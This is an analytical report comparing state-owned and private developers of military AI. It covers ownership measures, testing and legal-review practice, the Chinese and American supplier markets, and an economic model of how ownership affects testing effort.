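# State-Owned and Private Developers of Military AI: Which Better Supports Safety Evaluation and Oversight

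## Ownership, safety evaluation and oversight defined

Armed forces get artificial intelligence (AI) from companies that their governments own, from private companies and from their own laboratories. *Frequently asked questions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists its uses as including autonomous weapons, decision-support software, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. The harm from a fault can range from wasted fuel in logistics to the deaths of the wrong people in targeting, so it matters whether anyone tests these systems properly before soldiers use them, and whether anyone outside the developer can check, correct or stop them.

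A developer's ownership could affect both safety evaluation and oversight. A government can give orders to a company it owns. A private company can walk away from a contract, and its investors lose money when a product fails. These differences alone are weak evidence for either type of ownership, because an owner can use its power to rush a test as easily as to require one.

### Kinds of owner

A state-owned firm is a company in which a government, or a body it controls, holds a majority of the votes. One example is the French warship builder Naval Group, in which the French state holds over 60% of the shares, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A private firm is a company that private investors control. It may be an established arms maker, a start-up funded by venture capital or a developer of general-purpose AI models. In-house development is work that a ministry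 or armed force does with its own staff, without a company as supplier.

Several kinds of firm fit these definitions badly. The most common is a firm in which the state holds a minority stake. The French state owns 11.6% of the engine maker Safran, and the American government owns 10% of the chipmaker Intel through an August 2025 deal cited in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Return of the Shareholder State Affects Corporate Governance*. People who classify firms disagree about such cases. Transparency International's *Safran S.A* (2021) tags the company as both "public" and "state-owned enterprise". Safran is not state-owned under the majority-of-votes test, so two studies with different definitions could classify it differently.

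A golden share is a special class of share that gives its holder, usually a state, control rights disproportionate to the money invested. The European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI, 2026) traces the spread of golden shares to the privatisations of the 1980s and 1990s, especially in Britain, where the government sold utilities and defence companies but often kept one share that let it veto mergers, appoint directors or block changes to corporate structure. European Union law has since limited golden shares, according to a Verfassungsblog (2025) article on the one the American government obtained in U.S. Steel. The rights ECGI lists concern who owns and runs the company, so a ministry that can veto a takeover does not thereby gain a right to see test reports.

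Foundations own some firms, in whole or in part. Because a foundation has no shareholders, the classification of these firms depends on who controls the foundation's board. A firm is private if a family controls its foundation and state-owned if a ministry does. In government-owned, contractor-operated plants, the state owns the buildings and machines and a private company runs them under contract. Owning the machines matters a good deal in a shell factory. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a contractor's engineers training a model on a ministry's computers with the ministry's data. That developer is private, although the state owns nearly everything except the engineers' skill.

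### Ownership is not control

*Who controls the defence industry?* (Becht, Mejino-López and Wolff, 2026) has the best measurements of how far states control arms companies. ECGI and Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, have both issued it as a working paper. The researchers used a large language model to extract governance data from companies' annual reports, and supplemented it with hand-coding. The ECGI abstract lists the sample as 107 companies in 24 countries, while Bruegel's later version lists 112 companies.

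From these data they built a State Influence Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It adds up the state's voting power, any devices that enhance its votes (extra votes for long-held shares, for instance), its rights to appoint directors and its vetoes. These are some of the scores that Becht and colleagues report:

| Company | Country | State's equity | State Influence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVIC, Rostec, HAL, Rafael | China, Russia, India, Israel | 100% | 100 |
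| Thales | France | 26.6% | 75 |
| Safran | France | 11.6% | 75 |
| Airbus | Netherlands (French, German and Spanish stakes) | 25.7% | 66.7 |
| Leonardo | Italy | 30.2% | 50 |
| Dassault Aviation | France | 0% | 45.8 |
| BAE Systems | Britain | 0% (golden share) | 33.3 |
| Hensoldt | Germany | 25.1% | 20 |
| Rheinmetall | Germany | 0% | 4 |
| Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing | United States | about 0% | about 0 |

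The middle rows show that a larger state shareholding does not always bring more formal influence. The British government owns none of BAE Systems but has more formal influence there than the German state has in Hensoldt, where it owns a quarter of the shares. Safran scores the same as Thales, although the state's stake in it is less than half as large. Dassault in France and the Turkish drone maker Baykar are family-controlled, and the Swedish Wallenberg family's foundations control Saab. In such companies, the paper attributes the state's leverage to procurement contracts, export licences and regulatory approvals.

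The United States scores zero on the index, which counts formal rights in the company, but Washington can exert a great deal of control without owning shares. It mostly does so through security agreements, the companies' dependence on government revenue, and the movement of staff between the companies and government. Under a security agreement, the Pentagon can require the foreign parent of an American defence supplier to stay out of the supplier's management. *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (Verstein, 2017) describes a Pentagon agency whose main work is to ask companies to entrench their boards against their own shareholders, with former spies and military officers as the managers.

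A second measure, the State Restraint Index, measures the limits that a state voluntarily accepts on its use of its influence. Airbus scores 65 for restraint and 66.7 for influence, and European companies that score high on one tend to score high on the other. Becht and colleagues interpret this restraint as a credible promise to private investors, who would otherwise fear that ministers will run the firm for political ends. The promise may be bad for safety, because a government that has agreed to stay out of management will find it harder to intervene as a shareholder over a bad test result and has to act as a customer or regulator instead.

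Neither index measures safety. A state's influence score rises if the state can veto the sale of a subsidiary but not if it can inspect training data, so a score of 75 is no evidence that anyone examines the product more closely.

### Testing, legal review and oversight

Safety evaluation is testing and analysis to find out whether a system behaves as intended, how it fails and how often. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices and separates three tasks that people often conflate. Testing produces data about behaviour under stated conditions. Evaluation assesses those data against stated criteria. Someone, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system, weighing the evaluation against military need, cost and schedule. A system can therefore be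 fielded even when competent testing has found problems with it.

Developmental testing takes place during design, to find and fix faults. The developer and the programme office (the part of a defence ministry that buys a system and is responsible for its cost and schedule) usually run it. Operational testing comes later and checks whether the system is fit for service. Congress defined it in the U.S. Code's *Title 10* as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". The same law makes the Pentagon's director of operational testing independent of the officials who buy weapons.

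Legal review is a separate duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Each member state must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The article covers study and development as well as purchase, and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that it is one of the few rules of the law of war that also apply in peacetime. A reviewing lawyer needs test results to determine whether forces can use the system lawfully, for example whether it can tell soldiers from civilians. According to Mouratidi, in *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies*, the duty also covers decision-support software, and a review implicitly examines the developer's design decisions. The state has the same legal obligation whoever owns the developer,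 though the lawyer still needs access to those design decisions.

Oversight is the power of someone outside the development team to see evidence, demand changes, and stop a project or punish misconduct. A defence ministry has the most oversight power because it writes the contract and can refuse delivery. A legislature approves the funding and can summon officials. Under the U.S. Code, the test director's reports on major programmes go to both the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defence committees. State auditors examine spending and performance, often years later, and can usually only make recommendations. Courts can punish, but only if someone brings a case, and Mouratidi expects adjudication of violations of the law of war to remain slow and exceptional.

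### What is harder to test in AI

A target-recognition model for a small drone marks vehicles in the drone's footage as tanks, and an operator decides whether to strike. If 10,000 vehicles pass, of which 100 are tanks, and the model finds 95 of the tanks but wrongly marks 2% of the other 9,900 vehicles, it produces 198 false alarms. Its accuracy, the share of all vehicles it gets right, is 98%. Its recall, the share of real tanks it finds, is 95%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are really tanks, is 95 out of 293, or 32%. All three figures are true of the same model, so a supplier can quote only the accuracy without lying, and whoever writes the test plan decides which figure counts.

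The drone and its numbers are invented, but such numbers would concern a tester of any sensor. Machine learning adds further problems. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Its reasons include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, opacity, and dependence on training data.

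Training data come first because the drone's model learned to recognise tanks from labelled pictures, and reading the code will not show an inspector the rule it learned. If most of the tanks in the pictures stood on grass, the model may have learned to rely on the grass. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, addresses this by splitting the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, which must not be used to evaluate operational performance. They tune it on the second and share the third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth, independent set that shares no pictures with the others, so that developers cannot train the model for the test. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and leaves out generative AI, so it fits the drone better than it would a chatbot that drafts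 battle plans.

Updates also complicate safety evaluation. Unlike an artillery fuse, a recognition model may change within months of passing its tests, because the supplier has retrained it to keep up with changes in enemy camouflage. Even "frozen" models, which do not learn in use, need constant monitoring and retraining, and Mouratidi concludes that buying military AI is more like buying a service than a product. Some states would like to take over maintenance after the sale but admit that they lack the expertise. Each update weakens the earlier test evidence, and only retesting can show by how much. The Department of Defense therefore wants programmes to set criteria for retesting after fielding, and testers to support ways of reverting to an earlier version. It is also an open question when a learning system needs a new legal review, and *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks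 to experience with cyber weapons for an answer.

The third difficulty is failure in conditions that the test sampled too little or not at all. Suppose the drone's model errs on 2% of pictures taken in clear weather and 30% of those taken in snow. If 5% of the test pictures show snow, the measured error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. On a winter front where 80% of the pictures show snow, it is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%, even though the model is unchanged and the test was conducted honestly. Testing on more pictures in the same proportions would make the 3.4% estimate more precise, but no closer to the error rate on that front. A tester who did not know that snow matters might have included no snow pictures and reported an error rate of 2%.

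An enemy can also create such conditions with a painted patch that makes the model misread an image. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes how specialist reviews miss this attack because the security team tests the software for known weaknesses, the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable, and neither checks for manipulated images.

### The same model from two firms

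Suppose a state-owned firm and a private firm each deliver the drone's model, and the two files are identical down to the last learned parameter. A test of the delivered files would find no difference, because the models make the same mistakes when run on the same drone and shown the same pictures. If ownership affects safety, it does so through what people do, such as which pictures the firm collected, what faults its engineers looked for, and whom they told. The files would also stop being identical once either firm retrained its model.

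If an engineer finds the snow problem after delivery, someone has to decide whether the firm reports it, whether government testers get the training pictures, and who pays for a six-month delay. The private supplier may also have written a usage restriction into the deal, a contractual or technical limit on what the customer may do with the AI, and someone has to decide whether it covers a winter offensive. A contract can settle some of these questions. Economists call the right to decide whatever the contract does not cover residual control rights, and in their theory, ownership confers this right. The government ultimately holds it in the state-owned firm, while in the private firm it belongs to the investors and the managers they appoint, so the ministry has to bargain, threaten to buy elsewhere or change the law.

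State ownership does not necessarily make the drone safer. The ministry that holds the shares may not be the one that buys the drone, and a government in a hurry can use its residual rights to conceal the snow problem. If this argument is right, ownership should matter less when a contract specifies more. The US Department of Defense already tells testers to work with programme managers on contracts that secure access to training data, models and training methods. A private supplier under such a contract could be more open to inspection than a state-owned supplier that has never signed one.

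### The trouble with comparing China and America

Comparing China's state arms groups with America's private ones cannot isolate the effect of ownership on safety evaluation and oversight. Their ownership could hardly differ more, with influence scores of 100 and about 0, but the two countries also differ in their courts, press, legislatures and what an engineer risks by complaining. If American systems turned out to be better tested, the cause might be private ownership, or it might be Congress.

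The big state arms companies in India and Israel also score 100, but they answer to elected parliaments. Comparing them with the Chinese groups helps a little to separate the effects of ownership from those of the political system. Ownership is roughly the same in both sets of companies, so it cannot explain any gap between them.

Pairs of firms within one country are more useful for comparison because both firms face the same ministry, parliament and judges. One such pair in France is Naval Group, which is majority state-owned, and Dassault, in which the founding family's holding company has almost 70% of the shares, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. But Dassault's influence score is 45.8, so the pair compares a firm under much state influence with one under somewhat less. Naval Group also builds warships while Dassault builds aircraft, and this difference may be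 related to their ownership. Becht and colleagues find their results consistent with the theory that states take control where equipment has few other uses and where buyer and seller cannot do without each other. If the theory is right, state-owned firms will tend to make products with a single customer and no civilian market, which may be harder to test whoever makes them.

A good comparison therefore pairs a state-owned developer with a private one that makes similar products under the same government, ideally with the same testers. Failing that, it is useful to study a company that moved between state and private ownership while its country's institutions stayed the same. Britain's privatised defence firms are examples, but the main sales took place in the 1980s and 1990s, so they offer little direct evidence about the AI that armed forces buy now.

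## How state-owned and private developers came to share military AI

### American contractors and European privatisation

The United States had a large private arms industry long before it had AI. In 1934 a Senate committee under the Republican Gerald Nye began eighteen months of hearings on the profits that arms makers had earned from the First World War. In *Arms Markets*, Stavrianakis (2026) describes a popular belief at the time that industrialists at firms such as DuPont were encouraging conflict between states to raise their margins. The belief survives today, but she thinks it puts too much weight on private ownership, because states shape the arms market as both customers and owners.

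The big American arms companies are still privately owned. Asset managers own 74% of Lockheed Martin, the largest such company. But nearly three quarters of Lockheed's $75 billion in sales in 2025 came from the United States, where the government is its main buyer. More than half of the Pentagon's spending goes to contractors.

Stavrianakis also argues that private ownership is convenient for both companies and governments. When critics ask how weapons came to be used in human rights violations, arms companies cite the government's export laws, while officials say that information about the products is commercially confidential. This could weaken public oversight of private firms, although a state-owned firm's papers may be just as secret. Commercial confidentiality matters less to the Pentagon's own testers, who can read whatever the contract entitles them to.

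The British government sold defence companies in the privatisations of the 1980s and 1990s, which ECGI's *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism* associates particularly with Margaret Thatcher. It later broke up its defence research agency, and part of the agency became the private company QinetiQ. Privatisation spread to France, Germany and other European countries, according to Verfassungsblog, but continental governments kept more of their arms industries. The Spanish state still owns all of the shipbuilder Navantia, for example, and France and Italy have large minority stakes in Thales and Leonardo.

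Military budgets fell after the Cold War, and arms companies responded with mergers, joint ventures and foreign acquisitions. The British government holds a golden share in BAE Systems, but the company now sells at least as much to the Pentagon as to the British defence ministry, so it has to satisfy both customers.

Some continental European firms with state shareholders have since entered AI by buying other companies. In 2024 Safran, in which the French state has a minority stake, acquired Preligens, a private French AI start-up, and renamed it Safran AI. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the latest ranking from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports the acquisition. It also attributes part of Thales's 11% growth in arms revenue in 2024 to demand for its AI and quantum technologies.

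### State groups in China and Russia

China's arms industry consists mainly of state-owned groups, and the country's leaders have tried for almost five decades to connect them with the civilian economy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) describe two main versions of this policy in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, a Georgetown University study. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged the defence groups to make civilian products and dual-use ones, which have both civilian and military uses. The groups still do a lot of civilian business. Arms brought in 25% of revenue at the aircraft maker AVIC in 2024 and 23% at the land-weapons maker NORINCO, compared with 91% at Lockheed Martin, according to Scarazzato and colleagues' figures.

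The second version is military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made a pillar of his defence policy. Deng wanted the defence groups to help the civilian economy, whereas Xi also wants civilian companies and universities to help the armed forces. McFaul and colleagues give two reasons for this. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) would gain access to technology that the defence groups lacked, and those groups would face some competition from outside bidders.

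The state groups had faced very little competition. For most major weapons, only they could compete, and the PLA usually went straight to a single supplier. *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita on research by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, explains how the PLA paid. The supplier recovered its costs plus a profit of 5%, so it earned 5 million yuan on a missile that cost 100 million to make and 10 million on one that cost 200 million. Suppliers therefore had no reason to cut costs, although in principle the formula covered extra testing as well as waste.

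In 2019 the Chinese government and the military's top command issued new pricing rules. The PLA continued to buy directly from suppliers but made more use of tenders and competitive negotiation. Prices fell, and one NORINCO subsidiary blamed the new pricing mechanism for its lower revenue. Between 2021 and 2025, defence revenue adjusted for inflation fell by 10% at NORINCO and by 14% at CASC, which builds rockets and ballistic missiles, but rose by 18% at AVIC. The state-owned groups have also raised capital by selling shares in their subsidiaries on the Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hong Kong exchanges. Stavrianakis describes the result as a more hybrid supply base, in which technology companies such as Huawei and Lenovo work alongside the state-owned groups.

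An anti-corruption campaign has also held down revenue. The authorities removed the chair of NORINCO's board in 2024, and the government reviewed or delayed some of the company's major contracts. The Communist Party expelled AVIC's former head in 2025, partly for what it called superstitious practices. These cases show that the Chinese state can punish the managers of companies it owns. They are weak evidence that people in China lose their jobs over badly tested weapons, because the reported accusations concern corruption and personal conduct.

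Russia has moved towards tighter state control. Stavrianakis writes that since 2010 Vladimir Putin has increased government ownership of the defence industry, settled much of the infighting between companies and officials, and made himself the arbiter of major decisions. During the war in Ukraine, the state has also taken back some companies on the grounds that their privatisation was illegal.

Rostec, a state corporation with hundreds of subsidiaries, including the rifle maker Kalashnikov, now controls about 75% of Russian military production. Full state ownership has not kept private interests out. The Pandora Papers, a leak of financial records, showed that Rostec's director, Sergei Chemezov, and his family had accumulated more than $400 million in assets through offshore companies. State ownership has not brought much transparency either. SIPRI used to rank seven of Rostec's subsidiaries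 separately, but it now lists only the parent, a holding company that makes nothing itself, because it lacks data.

Russian arms makers still depend heavily on foreign electronics, which sanctions restrict, and they are short of skilled workers. Military AI developers also most need chips and engineers. In 2024, Rostec agreed a partnership with Moscow State University in fields such as quantum technology and industrial engineering, as one way to address the shortage.

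### Why the Pentagon turned to commercial firms

The Pentagon funded some of the research from which the American technology industry grew. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, traces Google's search engine partly to Pentagon-funded work to help intelligence agencies organise internet data, and Apple's assistant Siri to a 2002 programme on military decision-making. By the late 2010s, though, technology companies had the engineers, data and computing power needed for AI, and the Pentagon had to pay for access to them.

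The US Department of Defense admitted in 2018 that its "multiple disjointed and stovepiped information systems" could not keep up with its growing reliance on data and AI. In 2022 it awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. The Army has also spent more than $100 million since 2021 on having Scale AI label training data. In 2025 the Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as reserve lieutenant colonels to gain their expertise. Their companies stand to gain from the technology adoption they advise on, although the Army says the executives will have no part in its contracts.

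Project Maven was the first large test of this approach. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 as a pilot with Palantir, Google (which later withdrew) and other technology companies. Analysts had far more drone footage than they could watch, so the companies were to develop computer vision, software that recognises things in images, to search the footage and satellite pictures for people and objects of interest. Maven later took in phone locations, social media and radar data as well, and the military has used it to identify targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. It is now a programme with its own line in the defence budget. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on the Maven Smart System, which brings together the data and the tools to analyse them. That is almost three times what it first budgeted in 2024.

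Companies with commercial expertise can still fail to deliver a working product. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets that would use AI to help soldiers interpret their surroundings. Microsoft failed to produce an effective prototype, and the Army eventually transferred the contract to Anduril, a maker of autonomous drones and surveillance systems.

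Anduril and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, have grown faster than almost all other large defence contractors. Toh and Ayoub measured this from procurement records:

| | Palantir | Anduril |
|---|---|---|
| First year with over $10 million in defence revenue | 2011 ($15 million) | 2019 ($27 million) |
| Defence revenue, fiscal year 2025 | $903 million | $912 million |
| Median annual growth, 2016–2025 | 54% | 143% |

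Anduril's median annual growth was the highest among the 100 contractors with the most defence revenue in 2025, and Palantir's was the fifth highest. The medians make the growth look a little steadier than it was, because a median does not reflect how bad the worst years were. Revenue still grew very fast between the first and last figures in the table, at a compound rate of about 34% a year for Palantir and 80% for Anduril.

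Palantir and Anduril still do far less defence business than the traditional contractors. Toh and Ayoub put Lockheed Martin's defence revenue in 2025 at $76 billion, and the combined figure for Palantir and Anduril is about 2.4% of that. The $76 billion is more than Lockheed's total sales that year, so the figures probably measure money committed in contracts rather than money received. Investors expect the gap to narrow. In early 2026 Palantir's market value was $324 billion, more than that of four of the five largest American arms companies.

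Developers of general-purpose models followed in July 2025, when the Pentagon engaged OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to prototype AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) for "a variety of mission areas". By March 2026 it had certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for use on classified systems and launched a platform based on Google's Gemini for its workforce. According to Toh and Ayoub, American forces used Claude in the January 2026 attack on Venezuela and, in February, to analyse intelligence and identify targets for strikes on Iran.

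The Pentagon commissioned Maven's software, so its programme office could take part in developmental testing from the start. Claude and Gemini began as commercial products, and their developers had made most of the design decisions by the time the Pentagon became a customer. Pentagon testers can examine the finished models and any military adaptations of them, but they came too late to influence how the companies trained the originals.

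The Pentagon may also have no direct contract with the company that made the component it wants to examine. Anthropic supplies its model to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems, and the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Palantir for key parts of their technology. If one of their drones failed because of a fault in Palantir's software, investigators might need both the drone maker and Palantir to cooperate to find the fault.

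### Who sells AI to the Chinese armed forces

China's armed forces also buy AI from young companies, although state groups remain their leading suppliers. McFaul and colleagues studied these purchases using 2,857 contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a large language model, and counted a contract as AI-related if it supported the development or deployment of AI-enabled or autonomous technology. This definition covers simulators, logistics software and testing tools as well as vision models and autonomous vehicles. They then used language models to extract the bidders, winners and prices, and checked a sample by hand.

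At least 3,789 organisations bid for these contracts, and 1,560 won one or more. The researchers focused on the 338 that won at least two, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and nontraditional vendors, which they define as companies that report no state ownership. The number of state-owned firms in the table below is 338 minus the other two groups. Their number of contracts is an estimate based on the contracts' total value, their average value and the share with no stated price.

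| Supplier | Number | Contracts won | Contracts per supplier | Total stated value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | about 410 | about 10 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | 7.7 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | 3.1 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors make up almost three quarters of the 338 suppliers and won the most contracts as a group, but most won only a few each. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties. The electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, while iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company and the most successful nontraditional vendor, won 20. State-owned firms also won larger contracts and took about 63% of the stated value.

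CETC's lead is partly due to the study combining the contracts of the group's dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. This is reasonable for measuring the group's weight in the market, but an institute in Nanjing that wins five contracts may work much like an independent laboratory. Institutes and laboratories under the state groups won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than half the total value of the state-owned firms' contracts.

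Most of the nontraditional vendors are young and small. Two thirds were founded after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017. Officials were encouraging civilian firms to work in defence during those years, but the Chinese technology sector as a whole was also growing rapidly, and McFaul and colleagues do not claim that military-civil fusion caused the rise in new vendors. They found that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63% for state-owned firms. This suggests that the bidding is fairly open, but the notices name only the three most competitive bidders, so the true success rates must be lower and the gap between them could be larger.

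A nontraditional vendor is not necessarily a private firm. The researchers relied on what companies say about themselves, and expect that many of the vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, for example, counts as a nontraditional vendor although two provincial-level governments have invested heavily in it and its founder used to design fighters at an AVIC institute. It sold the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA's missile force, in one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state groups supplying a complete weapon system. If the Chinese state has informal influence over such a company, the difference in oversight between it and AVIC may be smaller than one would expect from how they are classified.

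The data are also a poor guide to the most important weapons. They exclude classified contracts and lack a set of notices from early 2023. The listed prices total only $535.5 million, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. State groups are still largely protected from competition for major weapons, so their share of all Chinese military AI is probably higher than their share of these notices.

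A few of the contracts concern testing. Beijing Jiaotong University won one for software to analyse uncertainty in reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error. A subsidiary of CASC, the state-owned group that developed the Rainbow-4 drone, won another for a system of performance measures for the drone's sensors. The PLA therefore paid a state-owned developer to help define how to assess equipment on the developer's own aircraft, though the contract's title doesn't show who runs the final tests or whether anyone else checks the measures.

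### Shares of world arms sales

The 100 largest arms companies earned $679 billion from military sales in 2024. Scarazzato and colleagues list these revenues by company but do not classify them by ownership. The ownership classifications in the table draw on Becht and colleagues' data, Stavrianakis's account and the ownership figures for Naval Group.

| Companies | Arms revenue, 2024 | Share of Top 100 |
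|---|---|---|
| Eight Chinese state groups | $88.3 billion | 13% |
| Rostec and United Shipbuilding Corporation (Russia) | $31.2 billion | 4.6% |
| Other majority state-owned firms: Israel Aerospace Industries, Rafael, Hindustan Aeronautics, Bharat Electronics, Naval Group, EDGE (United Arab Emirates), Navantia | $26.8 billion | 3.9% |
| Firms with minority state stakes: Leonardo, Airbus, Thales, Safran, Hensoldt | $46.6 billion | 6.9% |
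| American companies | $334 billion | 49% |
| British companies | $52.2 billion | 7.7% |
| All others | about $100 billion | 15% |

State-owned firms therefore account for at least 22% of the total. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because the last row likely includes a few more. It must be below 37%, because that row also includes private companies such as Rheinmetall and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. American and British companies, in which governments own almost no shares, account for 57%.

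Results that year were mixed for both state-owned and private companies. The Russian companies' revenue rose by 23% and the American companies' by 3.8%, while the Chinese companies' fell by 10%. Israel is one of the few countries where state-owned and private firms of similar size sell to the same armed forces. Its two state-owned companies earned a combined $9.9 billion, and the private company Elbit earned $6.3 billion.

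These are still the latest figures, as SIPRI will not publish its next set until December 2026. They cover all arms sales, so a company can account for a large share of them while doing little work on AI. Palantir, Anduril, OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the ranking, where the company in last place earned $1.07 billion from arms. SIPRI also leaves out the armed services' own manufacturing and maintenance units, so the figures cannot be used to work out how much governments make for themselves.

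## Incentives to build safely and penalties for failing to

Testing takes a developer time and money, while most of the benefit goes to the soldiers and civilians whom a faulty system would have harmed. How much a developer tests therefore depends partly on what it gains by being careful and what it loses if a badly tested system fails. These gains and losses could differ between state-owned and private firms.

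### An economic model of ownership

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models what changes when a government owns a supplier instead of hiring one. The paper applies the model mainly to prisons, but also to weapons.

In the model, an official who represents the public and a manager who runs the facility agree on a basic product at a fixed price. The manager can then make two kinds of effort that the contract does not cover. Effort e cuts costs by c(e) but also lowers quality by b(e). Effort i raises quality by β(i), net of the improvement's cost. Both parties can see the results, but neither could prove them to a court, so they cannot write a contract that rewards or forbids them.

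Ownership determines who has to approve a change. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, and keeps all the savings while the public bears the loss of quality. To be paid for an improvement, the owner has to bargain with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The owner therefore maximises c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i, which means adding effort until one more unit earns exactly what it costs:

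c′(e) = 1 and β′(i)/2 = 1

A public manager needs approval for cost cuts as well as improvements. The two sides bargain over the net gain, c(e) − b(e) + β(i), so the manager has to take the lost quality into account. But the government can also replace the manager and still use some of the manager's ideas. The symbol λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the gain that the government would lose without this particular person. The manager gets half of that share, so the conditions become:

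(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

The public benefits most when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1. Compared with this ideal, a private owner cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. A public manager does too little of both, and makes fewer improvements than a private owner unless λ is 1. Hart and colleagues conclude that private supply is always cheaper but its quality may be higher or lower.

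### A worked example

Suppose c(e) = 4√e, b(e) = 3√e, β(i) = k√i and λ = 0.5. A larger k means the same effort improves quality more.

The private owner sets 2/√e = 1, so e = 4. This saves 8 but lowers quality by 6 and takes 4 in effort, leaving the public worse off by 2. For improvements, the owner sets k/(4√i) = 1, so i = k²/16. The improvement is worth k²/4, or 3k²/16 after subtracting the effort. The total net gain is 3k²/16 − 2.

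The public manager cuts costs very little. The condition 1/(8√e) = 1 gives an effort of e = 1/64 and a net gain from cost cutting of 7/64. The manager's effort on improvements is i = k²/64, which yields k²/8, or 7k²/64 after subtracting the effort. The total net gain is 7k²/64 + 7/64. Private ownership does better if k² is more than 27, which means k above about 5.2.

The net gain counts money saved as well as quality, so it is not a measure of safety. The change in quality alone is k²/4 − 6 under private ownership and k²/8 − 3/8 under public ownership:

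| k | Net gain, private | Net gain, public | Change in quality, private | Change in quality, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.9 | −2.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 7.6 |

When k is 6, private ownership is better overall than state ownership but produces lower quality. A ministry that cared only about quality should prefer a private owner only if k is above about 6.7.

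These numbers are invented, and they differ from the paper in one respect. Hart and colleagues assume that each further cut does at least as much harm as the last, whereas 3√e rises more slowly as e grows. The calculation still works because c(e) − b(e) has the required shape.

The result is also sensitive to λ. If the government could not replace the manager at all (λ = 1), the public manager would make the same improvements as the private owner but without the harmful cost cutting, and public ownership would be better at every k. Skilled AI engineers are probably harder to replace than prison wardens, which slightly favours state ownership.

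### What a contract leaves out of testing

A contract for a drone's recognition model can require it to find 95% of the tanks in an agreed set of pictures. A clause that gets engineers to anticipate conditions missing from those pictures, such as snow, is much harder to write. If the developer reuses old pictures instead of paying for new ones taken in winter, the money it saves is part of c(e) and the additional errors on a winter front are part of b(e). If its engineers build a harder test than the contract requires and fix the problems it reveals, that work is part of effort i.

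Hart and colleagues favour private supply of weapons. They accept that cost cutting could significantly damage quality, but think that a government can largely prevent this by requiring weapons to meet "well-specified performance requirements". They also consider innovation very important in weapons design, and expect private suppliers to have stronger incentives to innovate than public employees.

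This conclusion depends heavily on the requirements. If they prevent half the damage in the example, so that b(e) is 1.5√e, private ownership has the higher net gain at every k, and it has the higher quality once k exceeds 4.5 instead of 6.7. Almost all of this change comes from the private firm, because the public manager was barely cutting costs and there was little damage to prevent. If the model is right, a ministry should put most of its effort into contractual test requirements when its supplier is private.

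AI makes such requirements harder to write. A few measurements cover most of what a gunner needs from an artillery fuse, but the Pentagon acknowledges in its guidance that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The argument for private supply is therefore weaker for a recognition model than for the weapons economists would have had in mind in 1997.

Frequent updates weaken it further. Hart and colleagues argue that governments should not contract out foreign policy, because they often change their minds and a private contractor could demand payment each time. Armed forces have a milder version of this problem if they need a model retrained whenever the enemy changes its camouflage. The ministry can agree prices in advance only for the kinds of update it can foresee.

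Hart and colleagues also use an argument about timing to explain why governments do not privatise their armed forces. A government that suspects a general of treason can fire him immediately, but it would have to wait for a private army to clearly breach its contract. Similarly, a ministry that owns a developer could replace its director over a suspicious test report, while a private firm's customer would need grounds in the contract to act. I don't think ministries routinely use this power, so I would not count it as a real advantage of state ownership for oversight.

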